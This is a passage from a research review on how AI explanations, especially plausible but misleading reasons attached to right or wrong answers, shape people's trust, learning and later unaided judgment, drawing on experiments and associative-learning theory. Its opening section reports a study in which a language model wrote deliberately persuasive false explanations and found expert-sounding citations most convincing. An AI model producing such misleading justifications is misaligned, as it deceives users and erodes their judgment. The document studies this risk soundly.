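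### Whether repeated bad reasons lower trust

In *When AI Persuades*, a study of explanations that an attacker might design to mislead, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) tested whether people grow more careful after seeing many bad reasons. They showed 205 people 40 questions each, with an AI's answer and explanation for every question. Ten answers were right and came with valid explanations. The other 30 were wrong, and a language model had written persuasive explanations for them. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and said what their trust depended on.

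In about 65% of cases, people said their trust depended on the explanation. In those cases, average trust was nearly the same for right answers (4.59) and wrong ones (4.53). When people instead relied on what they already knew, trust averaged 5.76 for right answers and 4.47 for wrong ones. The most persuasive misleading explanations used citations and statistics in a neutral tone, like an expert's report. Flattery and emotional language generally worked less well.

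Trust fell only slightly over the session, from about 4.9 to 4.5, even though three quarters of the answers were wrong. Trust in an answer did not measurably depend on whether the previous one was right, but it did seem to depend on whether people noticed the errors. After one "detected" attack, average trust in the next answer was 4.1, and after ten in a row it was nearly 2.0.

That steep fall is weaker evidence than it looks. Fan and colleagues counted an attack as detected whenever someone gave it a trust rating of 1 to 3, so low trust was both their sign of detection and the result they measured. A person who distrusts everything would produce a long run of "detections" followed by another low rating, without learning anything from the AI's mistakes. The small overall decline is better evidence that people adjust, and it suggests they adjust slowly.

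People also need errors to notice before they can make any such correction. Every misleading explanation in this experiment supported a wrong answer, so a participant who knew the subject could see that something was wrong. When the answer is right, the user doesn't have that clue, and feedback confirming the answer gives them more reason to trust the AI. In the experiment by Fan and colleagues, trust rose from 4.2 to above 5.8 over runs of valid explanations with right answers, although the way they defined runs makes this number uncertain too. A run of right answers with false reasons would probably look much the same to the user. Trust would then hold steady or grow as the user took in more false reasons, whether or not those reasons stayed with them once the AI was gone.

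### When a reason makes checking easier

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), whose work Danry and colleagues cite, found that explanations can also reduce overreliance when they make checking easy. On this view, people who accept an answer unchecked are often making a sensible choice, because checking would take more effort than it seems worth. Suppose an AI says only which exit of a large maze can be reached from the start. The reader has to solve the maze to check that. If the AI draws its route, the reader can see in seconds whether the line crosses a wall.

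Several other results fit this account. In the study by Fan and colleagues, on easy questions, where people could check the answer for themselves, participants' average trust was 3.69 for wrong answers and 4.98 for right ones. On hard questions, they trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones. The gap also depended on the subject. In mathematics and logic, where a reader can follow the steps, trust was 3.95 for wrong answers and 4.98 for right ones. In biology and medicine, where checking usually means knowing the facts, it was 5.10 for wrong answers and 4.76 for right ones.

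Danry and colleagues similarly found that people believed false headlines less (by an estimated 0.35 points) when the explanation, even if true, would not have supported the verdict. For example, a company's support for a politician doesn't establish that it is planning to expand. Readers can spot a gap like that without knowing anything about the company.

Checking an answer protects people less against a bad reason when the answer is right. In the maze task, the drawn route is both the answer and the reason, so one check covers both. In most tasks the two are separate. For example, a laboratory test that confirms a diagnosis does not test the reason given for it.

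Checking the reason may not help either. A student who checks the colour explanation against the list will find that violet, rose and lilac are all colours. To discover the mistake, she would have to look for a different rule, and she has little cause to do so when the answer is right and the reason seems to fit.

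## What people learn from right answers with wrong reasons

Accepting a bad reason affects a person's later judgment only if they retain some of it. The study of architectural styles by Spitzer and colleagues seems to be the only published experiment that tested for this by removing the AI after it had given advice that was always right. The abstract overstates the results.

### The experiment on architectural styles

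In August 2024, Spitzer and colleagues recruited people in the United States through an online platform and asked them to label photographs of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. The team chose these styles with help from architecture researchers, because the three share features and are hard to tell apart. After the team excluded people who didn't finish or clicked through without trying, 160 participants remained. Few of them probably knew much about architecture.

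Participants first read a correct description of each style. They then classified six photographs alone, twelve more with whatever help their group received, and finally six new ones alone. Each set contained the three styles in equal numbers, so guessing would get about 33% right. Participants earned a few pence for every correct answer. At the end, they described and explained each style in their own words.

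For the middle phase, the researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups of 40. One group worked without AI, and another saw only the AI's answer. The other two saw the answer with an explanation of up to three sentences, which was sound for one group and misleading for the other. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the explanations, and the researchers made sure every answer was right.

The misleading explanations described features of a different style from the one the AI had named, but the researchers left out any features that the photograph would disprove. For example, an explanation might call a building Art Nouveau because of its symmetrical front and evenly spaced windows, which the building does have but which are typical of Georgian architecture. Someone who knew the styles would notice the mismatch, and a beginner could too, because participants could open the correct descriptions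 at any time during this phase. These explanations are therefore easier to catch than the false rule about colours in the flower puzzle, which fitted its answer.

The table gives each group's average accuracy in the three phases and its score for explaining the styles. The "before" column is each group's final accuracy minus its reported gain.

| Group | Before | With help | After, alone | Explaining the styles |
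|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | about 54% | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2 |
| Advice alone | about 52% | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4 |
| Advice with sound explanations | about 59% | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0 |
| Advice with misleading explanations | about 52% | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6 |

While the AI was present, people given misleading explanations got on average about 0.75 fewer photographs right out of twelve than people given sound ones, a statistically significant difference (p = .021). The AI was always right, so each of their errors meant overriding correct advice.

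### Whether there was a misinformation effect

Spitzer and colleagues say they found a "misinformation effect", a term from memory research for the way false information received after an event distorts people's memory of it. They write that misleading explanations significantly impaired people's ability to do the task alone. But the final accuracy scores don't show this, and the researchers concede in their results section that the data do not support that hypothesis.

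People who had seen misleading explanations scored 9.2 percentage points lower than people who had seen sound ones, a difference of about half a photograph out of six. A one-sided test for harm gave a corrected p value of .085, above the usual threshold of .05. That value seems too low, because it matches a correction for only two comparisons. Correcting for all three, as the researchers did for the explaining scores, would give about .13.

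Much of the gap was also there at the start, when the group that later received sound explanations was about 7 points ahead, probably by luck. From the first phase to the last, that group gained 13.7 points and the group with misleading explanations gained 11.2, a difference of 2.5 points that is far from significant (p = .971). A six-photograph test is too noisy for either comparison to be decisive. Adjusting the final scores for the starting scores would probably put the true gap between 2.5 and 9.2 points.

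The comparison with advice alone matters more because it isolates the effect of adding a bad reason to a good answer. The difference was only 2.1 points (p = .356). But this is weak evidence that misleading explanations are harmless, because the reported statistics imply a margin of error of about 11 points either way. The experiment could have missed a moderately large harm.

The group with misleading explanations also finished 12 points above the group with no AI. The advantage was 11.7 points (p = .025) in a regression that controlled for workload, trust in AI and similar factors, but the difference in gains just missed significance (p = .061). Neither analysis suggests that these people ended up worse at the task than if they had never used the AI.

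But the group without AI is a weak baseline. Spitzer and colleagues don't mention giving participants feedback on their answers, so this group apparently never saw the correct labels, while everyone with AI saw twelve.

The claim that misleading explanations impaired people's judgment rests largely on how far accuracy fell when the help stopped. Accuracy fell by 22.7 points in the group given misleading explanations, but it also fell by 9.6 points in the group that never had AI help, perhaps because the last photographs were harder or people were tired. Subtracting those 9.6 points from each AI group's drop leaves 13.1 points for misleading explanations, 12.9 for advice alone and 10.4 for sound explanations.

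Spitzer and colleagues take this to mean that sound explanations help people keep what they have learned. But each of those three estimates has a standard error of 5 points, so the differences between them are too small to support that reading. The fall in performance is also a poor measure of learning, since losing a useful aid lowers performance regardless of what people have learned.

### The harm to stated understanding

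The better evidence of harm comes from what people wrote about the styles. People who had seen misleading explanations scored 54.6, while those who had seen only the advice scored 62.4. This is the only comparison in which the people shown misleading explanations did significantly worse once the AI was gone (corrected p = .046).

The result is fragile because a two-sided test with the same correction would give a p-value of about .09, although a one-sided test is defensible since Spitzer and colleagues had predicted the direction in advance. The gap is at most 0.4 of a point on the original scale of 0 to 5. Scores were also lower than with sound explanations and lower than with no AI, but neither difference was significant (corrected p = .104 and .241). In their discussion, Spitzer and colleagues rank this group's reasoning below that of people who had no AI, but that gap of 2.6 points could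 easily be chance.

People who read sound explanations also scored slightly lower than people who read none. This is odd, because if explanations shape what people can say about a style, true ones should have helped. It may be because everyone had already read good descriptions of the styles, so a sound explanation added little, while a misleading one could still confuse people. The grading may also have contributed. A language model marked the answers by comparing them with those same descriptions, so it may have given higher marks to people who repeated them than to people who used other true wording. Its marks agreed fairly well with those of two human raters (an intraclass correlation of .755, where 1 is perfect), but the groups' scores were so close that grading errors could still matter.

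Spitzer and colleagues compare their participants to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language. In their view, participants made the right decisions for the wrong reasons. The averages fit this view, since the group with misleading explanations classified buildings about as well as the group with advice alone but explained the styles less well. But averages can't show that the same people classified well and explained badly. Some may have done both well, while others did both badly.

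The scores also don't show that people learned a wrong rule. An irrelevant answer and a confidently false one both score zero, and the analysis of the photographs used overall accuracy, which hides any pattern in the mistakes. People may also have had little chance to learn a wrong rule, because an explanation could draw on either of the other two styles, and the false features may not have misled people in a consistent way.

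The experiment suggests that beginners who get right answers with misleading reasons may learn somewhat less than beginners who get sound reasons, and seem to understand the subject less well than if they had received the answers alone. It doesn't show that a skill eroded, because these people had little skill to begin with and their accuracy rose. Other researchers sometimes cite it as evidence of erosion anyway. Baer and colleagues, for instance, say it showed that incorrect explanations impaired people's ability to do the task independently afterwards.

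### What a fifteen-minute session leaves open

Participants saw twelve explanations and took the final test straight away, finishing the study in just under 15 minutes on average. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that longer exposure could entrench the misunderstandings, so their study may underestimate the harm. But the harm could also fade within days as people forget what they read, or shrink as they see buildings that contradict it. Without a delayed test, we can't tell which would happen.

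People could see the correct descriptions with one click, which gave them more protection than most chatbot users have. But every explanation in the group was false, while real systems mix true and false reasons. The true ones might correct the false ones or make them more believable.

Misleading explanations seem to have made the task more work for participants. Those who read them rated their workload at 33.6%, close to the 35.4% of people with no AI and above the 28–29% of people who read sound explanations or saw only answers. Perhaps some noticed that the reasons didn't fit the answers and tried to make sense of the mismatch. Yet they rated their trust in AI at 47.1%, almost as high as people who had read sound explanations (48.8%) and above people who had seen only answers (44.7%). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explanations raise trust whether or not they are correct. The evidence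 for this is weak at most, because the differences are small and people who had used no AI in the study rated their trust at 46.3%.

No one seems to have published a replication of the four-group design yet. A better version of the study would need more people, many more test photographs, feedback, and a delayed test.

### Explanations that are partly wrong

The architecture experiment compared entirely sound explanations with entirely misleading ones, but most flawed explanations from real systems fall somewhere between. The experiment by Baer and colleagues gives some idea of how the degree of error matters. People predicted how a simulated AI would classify line plots. Each line wandered at random, but one stretch, covering 15% of its length, contained an added peak (class A) or an added valley (class B). The random wandering produced peaks and valleys of similar size, so people needed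 the highlighting to know where to look.

For one group, the highlighting covered exactly the right stretch. For the others, the researchers moved it sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered that stretch. Participants practised on 20 lines, predicting the AI's classification of each and then seeing the actual one. The answers they saw during practice were right, but the accuracy of the reasons depended on the group. They then predicted 20 more without feedback and described the pattern they thought the AI was using.

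| Highlighting on the right stretch | Correct predictions (chance is 50%) | People who named the true pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Shifting the highlighting by 15% had no clear effect. Predictions were 6.6 points less accurate on average, with an uncertainty range from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7, and people named the true pattern about as often. At 70%, most of the learning disappeared, and nobody in the two lowest groups predicted more than 75% of the lines correctly. Dropping further to 55% made little difference. Baer and colleagues see this as a possible threshold, but it may also be that people already close to guessing can't get much worse.

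The accuracy figures reflect both what people learned and the highlighting itself, which stayed on screen during the final test and was as inaccurate there as in practice. Someone who had learned the rule could still go wrong if the highlighting drew their attention to an irrelevant peak. The written descriptions measure learning more directly. About 30% of people in the two groups with the most accurate highlighting named the true pattern, compared with 6% in the other two. Many of the rest described something else, such as an overall trend in the line. Baer and colleagues point out that an inaccurate explanation can lead people to a coherent understanding of the wrong feature.

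The participants also had trouble judging their own progress. Their ratings of the explanations' quality and of their own understanding of the AI matched their actual accuracy only when the highlighted explanations were fully correct.

Good explanations did not guarantee learning either. With perfect highlighting, scores fell into two clusters, one very high and one close to guessing, and nearly three quarters of people failed to name the pattern. Faulty highlighting mostly shrank the high-scoring cluster. If the same holds for other kinds of explanation, misleading ones would most harm the people who would otherwise have learned a lot, and an average across everyone would understate that harm.

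It is less clear how the 85% result applies to explanations in words. A slightly misplaced highlight still marks mostly the right area, but one wrong word, such as "raised" instead of "flat" in a description of a skin lesion, can reverse the rule a reader learns.

### When the AI stays on screen

Other experiments on misleading explanations have tested people only while the AI was helping them. In the bird study by Morrison and colleagues, participants identified species with help from an AI whose advice and explanations could each be right or wrong. Baer and colleagues summarise the study as finding that incorrect explanations made people less accurate, particularly non-experts. Some participants may have rejected correct advice because its explanation seemed strange, as apparently happened in the flower-puzzle experiment. Scores measured with the AI present can't distinguish this from learning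 something false about birds.

The trial with 111 medical students that Ong and colleagues described has the same problem because it scored people only while they could see the explanations. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) gave multiple-choice questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam to students who had finished their basic courses but not started their main clinical placements. According to *Study*, a news report on the trial by Solan (2026), students were right 21% of the time without explanations, 23% with correct ones and 9% with misleading ones.

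The trial also differs from the architecture experiment in a more basic way. Its misleading explanations argued for a particular wrong option, so they gave students wrong advice as well as a bad reason. When students who saw misleading explanations answered wrongly, they chose the promoted option 70% of the time, compared with 25% for students who saw no explanations. Across all answers, students chose the promoted option about 64% of the time with misleading explanations and about 20% without any.

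Teng and colleagues conclude that misleading explanations do more harm than correct ones do good. The evidence of harm is convincing, at least for wrong advice, but the small benefit from correct explanations is harder to accept. A score of 21% is about what guessing would give on questions with five options, so the questions seem to have been far too hard for these students. If the correct explanations had supported the right option as plainly as the misleading ones supported a wrong one, many more students should have chosen it. A score of 23% suggests that the two kinds of explanation differed in other ways besides accuracy.

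The confidence ratings are more relevant to right answers with wrong reasons. On a 3-point scale, students' average confidence was 1.42 without explanations, 1.90 with correct ones and 1.92 with misleading ones. Students who read correct explanations were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, but Solan reports that those who read misleading ones were about equally confident either way. People who can't tell when they are wrong have little reason to recheck what they read.

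Some evidence suggests that people keep making an AI's errors after they stop using it, but this evidence concerns wrong advice. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) re-examines a study by Vicente and colleagues (2025) in which medical trainees received advice from an AI with a systematic bias. The trainees repeated the bias when they later worked alone. They were also slightly more accurate on the kinds of cases that the AI had judged correctly, so the same experience seems to have both taught and misled them. An average over all the cases could have hidden one of these effects.

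These trainees had wrong answers to imitate. Someone who sees only right answers can carry an error into later work only by learning a false rule from the explanations and applying it to a new case. That requires more of the person, so the effect is likely to be weaker and harder to detect than the one Vicente and colleagues found.

### People who already know the subject

No published study seems to have given experts right advice with misleading explanations and then tested them without the AI. Such a study would show whether bad reasons can damage existing skill. Experts might be safer than beginners because they can compare an AI's reasons with their own rules, but they also have more skill to lose.

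The insulin experiment by He and colleagues comes closest to a test. In it, shuffled explanations reduced clinicians' benefit from the AI. Experts had first checked that none of the shuffled explanations happened to describe a rare but plausible case, so every one should have looked wrong to a specialist. But the clinicians could always see the AI's dose.

Larger studies of doctors have used wrong advice, and their results differ on how well expertise protects against it. In August 2026, Xu and colleagues published a study in *Nature Medicine* in which laypeople and physicians made diagnoses with an AI's help. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's department of biomedical informatics, gives the results. Written explanations from a language model raised laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong.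 Physicians' accuracy held steady even when bad advice came with a convincing rationale, and those with more clinical experience were more resistant.

Explanations may still have hurt the doctors' performance. According to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*, clinicians in the same study performed best when they saw only the AI's prediction. Participants also often found vague, generic rationales more convincing, which suggests that persuasiveness is a poor guide to which explanations are worth learning from.

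A trial of 44 physicians found less resistance to flawed AI advice. In the trial, reported in NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. For one group, the researchers had inserted serious clinical errors into ChatGPT's suggestions. About 70% of participants consulted it, and the group given flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

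The two results may not conflict. Xu and colleagues measured whether physicians reached the right diagnosis, while the trial's score combined several parts of their reasoning. A physician can pick up a bad argument from an AI and still reach the right diagnosis, and only the trial's score would reflect the bad argument.

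## How a wrong rule is learned and why it lasts

A misleading explanation usually presents some feature of a case as support for the answer. Whether the reader relies on that feature later depends both on what they learn from experience about which features go with which answers and on what they remember reading. A simple equation describes much of the learning from experience, and it implies that right answers alone should do little harm to someone who already knows the subject.

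### Learning which features to use

A feature that helps someone predict an answer is a *cue*. In the simplest models of learning, a person gives each cue a weight, adds up the weighted cues to make a prediction, and then finds out the answer. Each weight changes by this amount:

learning rate × value of the cue × (outcome − prediction)

The part in brackets is the person's error, so psychologists call this the *error-correction rule*, or delta rule. The learning rate is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far each error moves the weights. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner used the rule in 1972 to explain how animals learn to expect events such as food or shocks. In *A Unifying Probabilistic View of Associative Learning*, Gershman (2015) treats their model as the foundation of later theory but also lists findings it can't explain. For example, animals that have often heard a sound with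 no consequence are slower to learn about it later, although under their model hearing the sound alone should have produced no error and so no learning.

To see how the rule works, suppose a novice is learning to tell Art Nouveau buildings (scored +1) from Art Deco ones (−1). Ornament is a valid cue because it is always plant-like (+1) on the Art Nouveau buildings and geometric (−1) on the Art Deco ones. An AI labels every building correctly but gives a false cue, window shape, as the reason. Its explanation is that tall windows (+1) mark Art Nouveau and wide windows (−1) mark Art Deco. The two cues happen to agree on 90% of the buildings in this town.

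If the novice believes the explanations and looks only at the windows, the ornament counts as 0 in the equation and its weight can't change. The weight on the windows also starts at 0. With a learning rate of 0.2, the first Art Nouveau building with tall windows produces an error of 1 and raises that weight to 0.2. The next one produces an error of 0.8 and raises it to 0.36. The weight eventually hovers around 0.8, where each building that fits the window rule raises it by 0.04 and each exception lowers it by 0.36. Exceptions are nine times rarer, so the changes cancel out.

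The novice now labels 90% of buildings correctly and gets every exception wrong. More practice doesn't help, because a person who looks only at windows can respond to these errors only by trusting windows a little less.

A novice who looks at both cues learns the right rule from the exceptions. Suppose both weights have reached 0.5 when the novice sees a building with plant-like ornament and wide windows. The prediction is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, but the correct answer is +1. The error of 1 raises the weight on the ornament to 0.7 and lowers the weight on the windows to 0.3. Further exceptions push the weights towards 1 and 0. But if the practice buildings include no exceptions, both weights stay at 0.5. The novice then labels every practice building correctly but has to guess when the cues first disagree.

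| What the novice looks at | Exceptions in practice | Weights (ornament, windows) | Accuracy on all buildings in town | Accuracy on exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows only | 10% | 0, about 0.8 | 90% | 0% |
| Both cues | None | 0.5, 0.5 | 95% | 50% (guessing) |
| Both cues | 10% | 1, 0 | 100% | 100% |

Real learners seem to divide their attention less evenly. In *Observed attention allocation processes in category learning*, Matsuka and Corter had 26 people learn to diagnose invented patients from four symptoms. Either of two symptoms was enough to identify the disease perfectly. Participants had to click on a symptom to see it, so the researchers could measure how long they looked at each one. Most came to look mainly at one of the two useful symptoms, although several well-known models of learning predicted equal attention to both.

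This affects how researchers should read test scores. If half of a group relies on the ornament and half on the windows, the group will average 50% on the exceptions, just as if everyone were guessing, even though half of its members have learned a wrong rule. A misleading explanation could lead people to rely on the false cue, and individual scores would show this more clearly than the average.

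### Why right answers should not overwrite a sound rule

An expert in the same town starts with a weight of 1 on the ornament and 0 on the windows. She predicts every building correctly, so her error is always 0 and neither weight changes. According to the equation, as long as the labels were right, she could read a thousand explanations about windows, and look at the windows each time, without learning anything from them.

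Psychologists call this *blocking*. What a learner already knows about one cue prevents learning about another cue that appears with it. Leon Kamin discovered the effect in rats, as described in *Selectivity in associative learning* (Boddez, Haesen and colleagues, 2014). Kamin first paired a white noise with an electric shock, then presented the noise and a light together and paired both with the shock. The rats learned little about the light, apparently because they already expected the shock when they heard the noise.

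*Three Ways That Non-associative Knowledge May Affect Associative Learning Processes* describes a similar experiment with people. Participants see cue A lead to an outcome, then see A and B together lead to it. They also see C and D together lead to it. Afterwards, they often rate B as a much less likely cause than C or D, although the outcome followed all three equally often.

Blocking can be partial. *The fate of redundant cues* explains that the equation leaves the second cue with no weight only if learning about the first was complete. An expert with a weight of 0.8 on the ornament still makes an error of 0.2 on each building. If she then sees only buildings on which the cues agree, and looks at both, the cues share the correction and end up at 0.9 for the ornament and 0.1 for the false cue. She would still label the exceptions correctly, and by the same margin as before, since 0.9 −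 0.1 is 0.8.

Blocking is also less reliable than the equation implies. In *The Elusive Nature of the Blocking Effect*, Maes, Boddez and colleagues (2016) reported 15 failed attempts to produce it in rodents, though they accept that it is real. People also often keep learning when they have no errors left to correct. In *How people learn features in the absence of classification error*, Chen, Mo and Bott first taught participants that one feature, such as having airbags, identified a type of vehicle. Participants then classified vehicles from lists of eight features, although they needed only the one they already knew.

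Most groups learned about two or three of the seven unnecessary features on average. One group, which saw each list for only three seconds and then the correct label without the list, learned no more than chance would produce. Chen, Mo and Bott conclude that people mostly learned which features go together, a kind of learning that doesn't require an error.

An expert with time to read the AI's explanations might therefore come to associate tall windows with Art Nouveau. She would then hold this false belief alongside the true one. The vehicle experiments are only roughly comparable, because their extra features really were typical of each vehicle type.

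Blocking in people seems to depend partly on reasoning. Boddez and colleagues review experiments in which blocking weakened when participants did a second demanding task at the same time, perhaps because they no longer worked out that the extra cue added nothing. Blocking may therefore protect a busy expert less if they read an explanation without thinking it through.

Blocking can be a disadvantage for a beginner. Suppose someone uses an AI that is always right and gets outcome feedback after each case. Once they trust the AI, they can predict the feedback perfectly from its label. No error remains, so the equation predicts that they will learn nothing more about the buildings. People do somewhat better than this. In the architecture experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, people who saw only the AI's correct labels still improved, though they received no separate feedback and so had to treat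 the labels as the answers.

### What else could weaken an expert's rule

If right answers alone don't overwrite a sound heuristic, any erosion in experts' judgment must have another cause. One possibility is that the explanations lead the expert to stop looking at the ornament. What she knows about it then no longer affects her predictions, so she starts making errors, and her weight on the windows climbs to about 0.8, as the novice's did. Her judgment gets worse, but in this simple model she keeps the skill, because her weight on the ornament is still 1 and she would label the exceptions correctly again as soon as she looked at it.

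The equation covers only learning from outcomes, but a confident explanation that contradicts a rule can also persuade people to drop it. An expert might decide that she had always been wrong about ornament, or that the AI had noticed something she had missed. A run of right answers from the AI could make this more likely by raising her trust in it.

Forgetting, by contrast, would make the expert drift towards guessing on the exceptions, but it would never make her prefer the windows. Suppose her weight on the ornament fades from 1 to 0.6 while she leaves the labelling to the AI. If she then sees only buildings on which the cues agree, and looks at both cues, the weights rise to 0.8 for the ornament and 0.2 for the windows. The gap between them has shrunk from 1 to 0.6, and another round of fading and relearning would shrink it to 0.36.

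These causes would therefore produce different mistakes. An expert who has only forgotten should make scattered errors on the exceptions, while one whose attention has shifted, or who has come to believe the false rule, should get nearly all the exceptions wrong.

### Why more experience may not correct a wrong rule

Blocking protects wrong rules as well as right ones. Suppose a novice first sees only buildings that fit the window rule and learns a weight of 1 for the windows. If a teacher later points out the ornament, the novice still predicts every ordinary building correctly from its windows, so the equation gives the ornament no weight until the novice sees an exception.

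Even then, the novice may not be looking at the right feature. Boddez and colleagues cite eye-tracking studies in which people looked less and less at a blocked cue as training went on. In other experiments, people were slow to learn about such a cue later, even when it came to predict something new, apparently because they had learned to ignore it.

People also have little reason to re-examine a case after a right answer. Dolguikh, Tracey and Blair (2021), in *The ubiquity of selective attention in the processing of feedback*, analysed eye movements from six datasets on how people learn categories. When participants received feedback, they looked mainly at the features that mattered for the task. They examined the case more after an error than after a right answer, and they increasingly skipped the feedback as training went on. Skipping feedback may spare people some false reasons, but it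 also makes them less likely to discover that a rule they already hold is wrong.

Rich and Gureckis (2018), in *The limits of learning*, call a false belief that survives long experience a *learning trap*. Such traps can form because people's beliefs affect what they get to observe. For example, a doctor who orders biopsies only for moles with ragged edges will rarely find out about cancers with smooth edges. Rich and Gureckis found that people reliably fell into a trap caused by selective attention, even with measures in place that should have helped. So a wrong rule can last even when the evidence against it is easy to obtain, if following the rule keeps people from seeing that evidence.

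### Whether people keep an AI's mistakes

Two sets of experiments show that an AI can change how people judge cases for themselves. In both, the AI gave no reasons for its advice, which was sometimes wrong, so applying the results to an AI that gives right answers with misleading explanations is an inference.

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, had people judge images of invented tissue samples with dark and light cells. Participants first learned the correct rule (for half of them, that a sample with more dark cells than light ones is positive) and had to show that they could apply it. Some of them then judged more samples with labels from a pretend AI. The labels were always wrong for samples with 40% dark and 60% light cells, and right for every other kind.

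In the first experiment, with 169 students, those who saw the AI's labels made about three times as many errors on the critical samples as those who worked alone. The other two experiments also tested people without the AI.

| Experiment | Group | Errors on critical samples, first phase | Errors on critical samples, second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second (199 people) | AI, then alone | 35% | 18% |
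| Second | Alone throughout | 6% | 5% |
| Third (197 people) | AI, then alone | 37% | 33% |
| Third | Alone, then AI | 7% | 37% |

In the third experiment, the group that started with the AI did not make significantly fewer errors after the AI's labels disappeared. Practising alone first didn't protect the other group, whose errors rose from 7% to 37% when the AI arrived. Many participants followed the AI's bad labels despite knowing that it made mistakes. When Vicente and Matute asked afterwards, 58% of the people who had used the AI in the second experiment said they had noticed errors in its advice, as did 81% of all participants in the third.

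The pattern of errors suggests that people learned a wrong rule and were not just careless. Samples with 60% dark cells should be about as hard to judge as samples with 40%, but people who had used the AI got only 1–2% of the 60% samples wrong when working alone. The AI's mistake also spread a little to new cases. In the second experiment, participants judged five samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which have no correct answer. People who had used the AI gave the label matching its mistake to 2.9 of the five on average, compared with 2.2 for people who had not.

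Another possible explanation is that people needed time to get used to working alone again. Vicente and Matute point out that errors should then have faded over the unaided phase of the third experiment, but the errors did not fade. However, that phase had only 40 samples, and there was no later test. Individual scores also varied so widely that a minority of participants probably made most of the errors.

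These people knew the correct rule, but blocking didn't protect them, apparently because the AI's labels on the critical samples contradicted the rule and gave them an error to learn from. The paper doesn't mention any feedback, so the AI's label seems to have been the only answer they saw. If the labels had been right, people who knew the rule would have had nothing to correct. The experiments therefore show that AI advice can override a rule that people have just learned, but they don't suggest that correct advice would do so.

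Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, showed how a small bias can grow. They asked 50 people whether sets of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the sets were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers then trained an image classifier on those answers, and it classified sets as "more sad" 65% of the time. People's judgments were inconsistent, so favouring the more common answer helped the classifier predict them.

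A new group of 50 people then judged 300 sets. For each one, they gave their own answer, saw the classifier's answer, and could change their mind. Their first answers show whether they had learned from earlier rounds, since they hadn't yet seen the classifier's answer to that set. Before working with the classifier, they said "more sad" 49.9% of the time. This rose to 56.3% on average while they worked with it, and to 61.4% in the last block.

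People who saw other people's answers instead of the AI's did not drift this way. When the researchers presented the AI's answers as a person's, the figure in the last block was 55.3%, and when they presented people's answers as an AI's, it was 54.6%. The AI therefore seems to have influenced people partly because its answers were more biased and partly because people are more willing to follow what they believe is an AI.

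In a second task, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right. One algorithm overestimated by about 25 points on average. After working with it, people's own estimates were about 2 points higher than their starting level, and they underestimated how much it had influenced them. The task also gives some direct evidence about correct answers. When people worked with an algorithm that was always correct, their average error fell from 15.0 points to 13.5.

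Right answers without reasons therefore improved people's own estimates slightly. The researchers took all these measurements while people were still working with the algorithms, so the results don't show how long either effect would last. The task also had no rule that anyone could put into words. A false reason might have undone the benefit, or people might have ignored the reason and kept learning from the answers.

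### What false statements leave in memory

People may also remember and believe an explanation, whether or not they ever make an error. Three well-known findings from memory research, none involving AI, suggest how a false reason could persist.

The first is the misinformation effect, a term Spitzer and colleagues borrowed for their results. In *Semantic Integration of Verbal Information into a Visual Memory* (Loftus, Miller and Burns, 1978), students watched slides of a car accident that included either a stop sign or a yield sign. They then answered questions, one of which mentioned a sign. Later, 75% of students picked the slide they had seen if the question had mentioned the right sign, compared with 41% if it had mentioned the wrong one.

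McCloskey and Zaragoza (1985) questioned whether the false information had damaged the original memory. In *Misleading Postevent Information and Memory for Events*, they showed people a man picking up a tool, such as a hammer, and later told some of them that it was a screwdriver. The misled people did much worse than the others when asked to choose between a hammer and a screwdriver, but almost as well as the others when asked to choose between a hammer and a wrench (72% against 75%).

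Many of the misled people either still remembered the hammer or had never noticed it and relied on the later account. Later research did find a small loss of memory on this kind of test, but most of the effect seems to come from people reporting the false detail when it is available. An expert who reads misleading explanations may also still know the right rule but sometimes use the false one. That is a guess, because remembering a tool in a picture is very different from using a rule that has worked for years.

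The *continued influence effect* is the tendency to keep using a false claim after a correction. Johnson and Seifert studied it in *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (1994), using a story that Wilkes and Leatherbarrow devised in 1988. People read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. They read early on that a cupboard near where the fire started held paint and gas cylinders, and later that the cupboard had been empty. Many readers remembered the correction but still blamed paint or gas when asked, for example, why there had been explosions. They did this less when the reports also gave another cause, such as arson.

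Walter and Tukachinsky (2020) combined 32 studies, with more than 6,500 participants, in *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation in the Face of Correction*. On average, corrections did not completely remove the effect of false claims, but the remaining effect was small (a correlation of −.05). The experiments on the warehouse fire may therefore overstate the lasting effect of false claims. But when an AI gives a right answer for a wrong reason, people often get no correction of the reason. And a student who learns only that the colour explanation for the flower puzzle is false still has no other reason for the answer.

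The third finding is the *illusory truth effect*, in which people find a claim more believable when they have encountered it before. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the Conference of Referential Validity*, had students rate 60 plausible statements in each of three sessions, two weeks apart. The average rating of statements that appeared in every session rose from 4.2 to 4.7 on a 7-point scale, while ratings of new statements hardly changed. The rise was similar for true and false statements.

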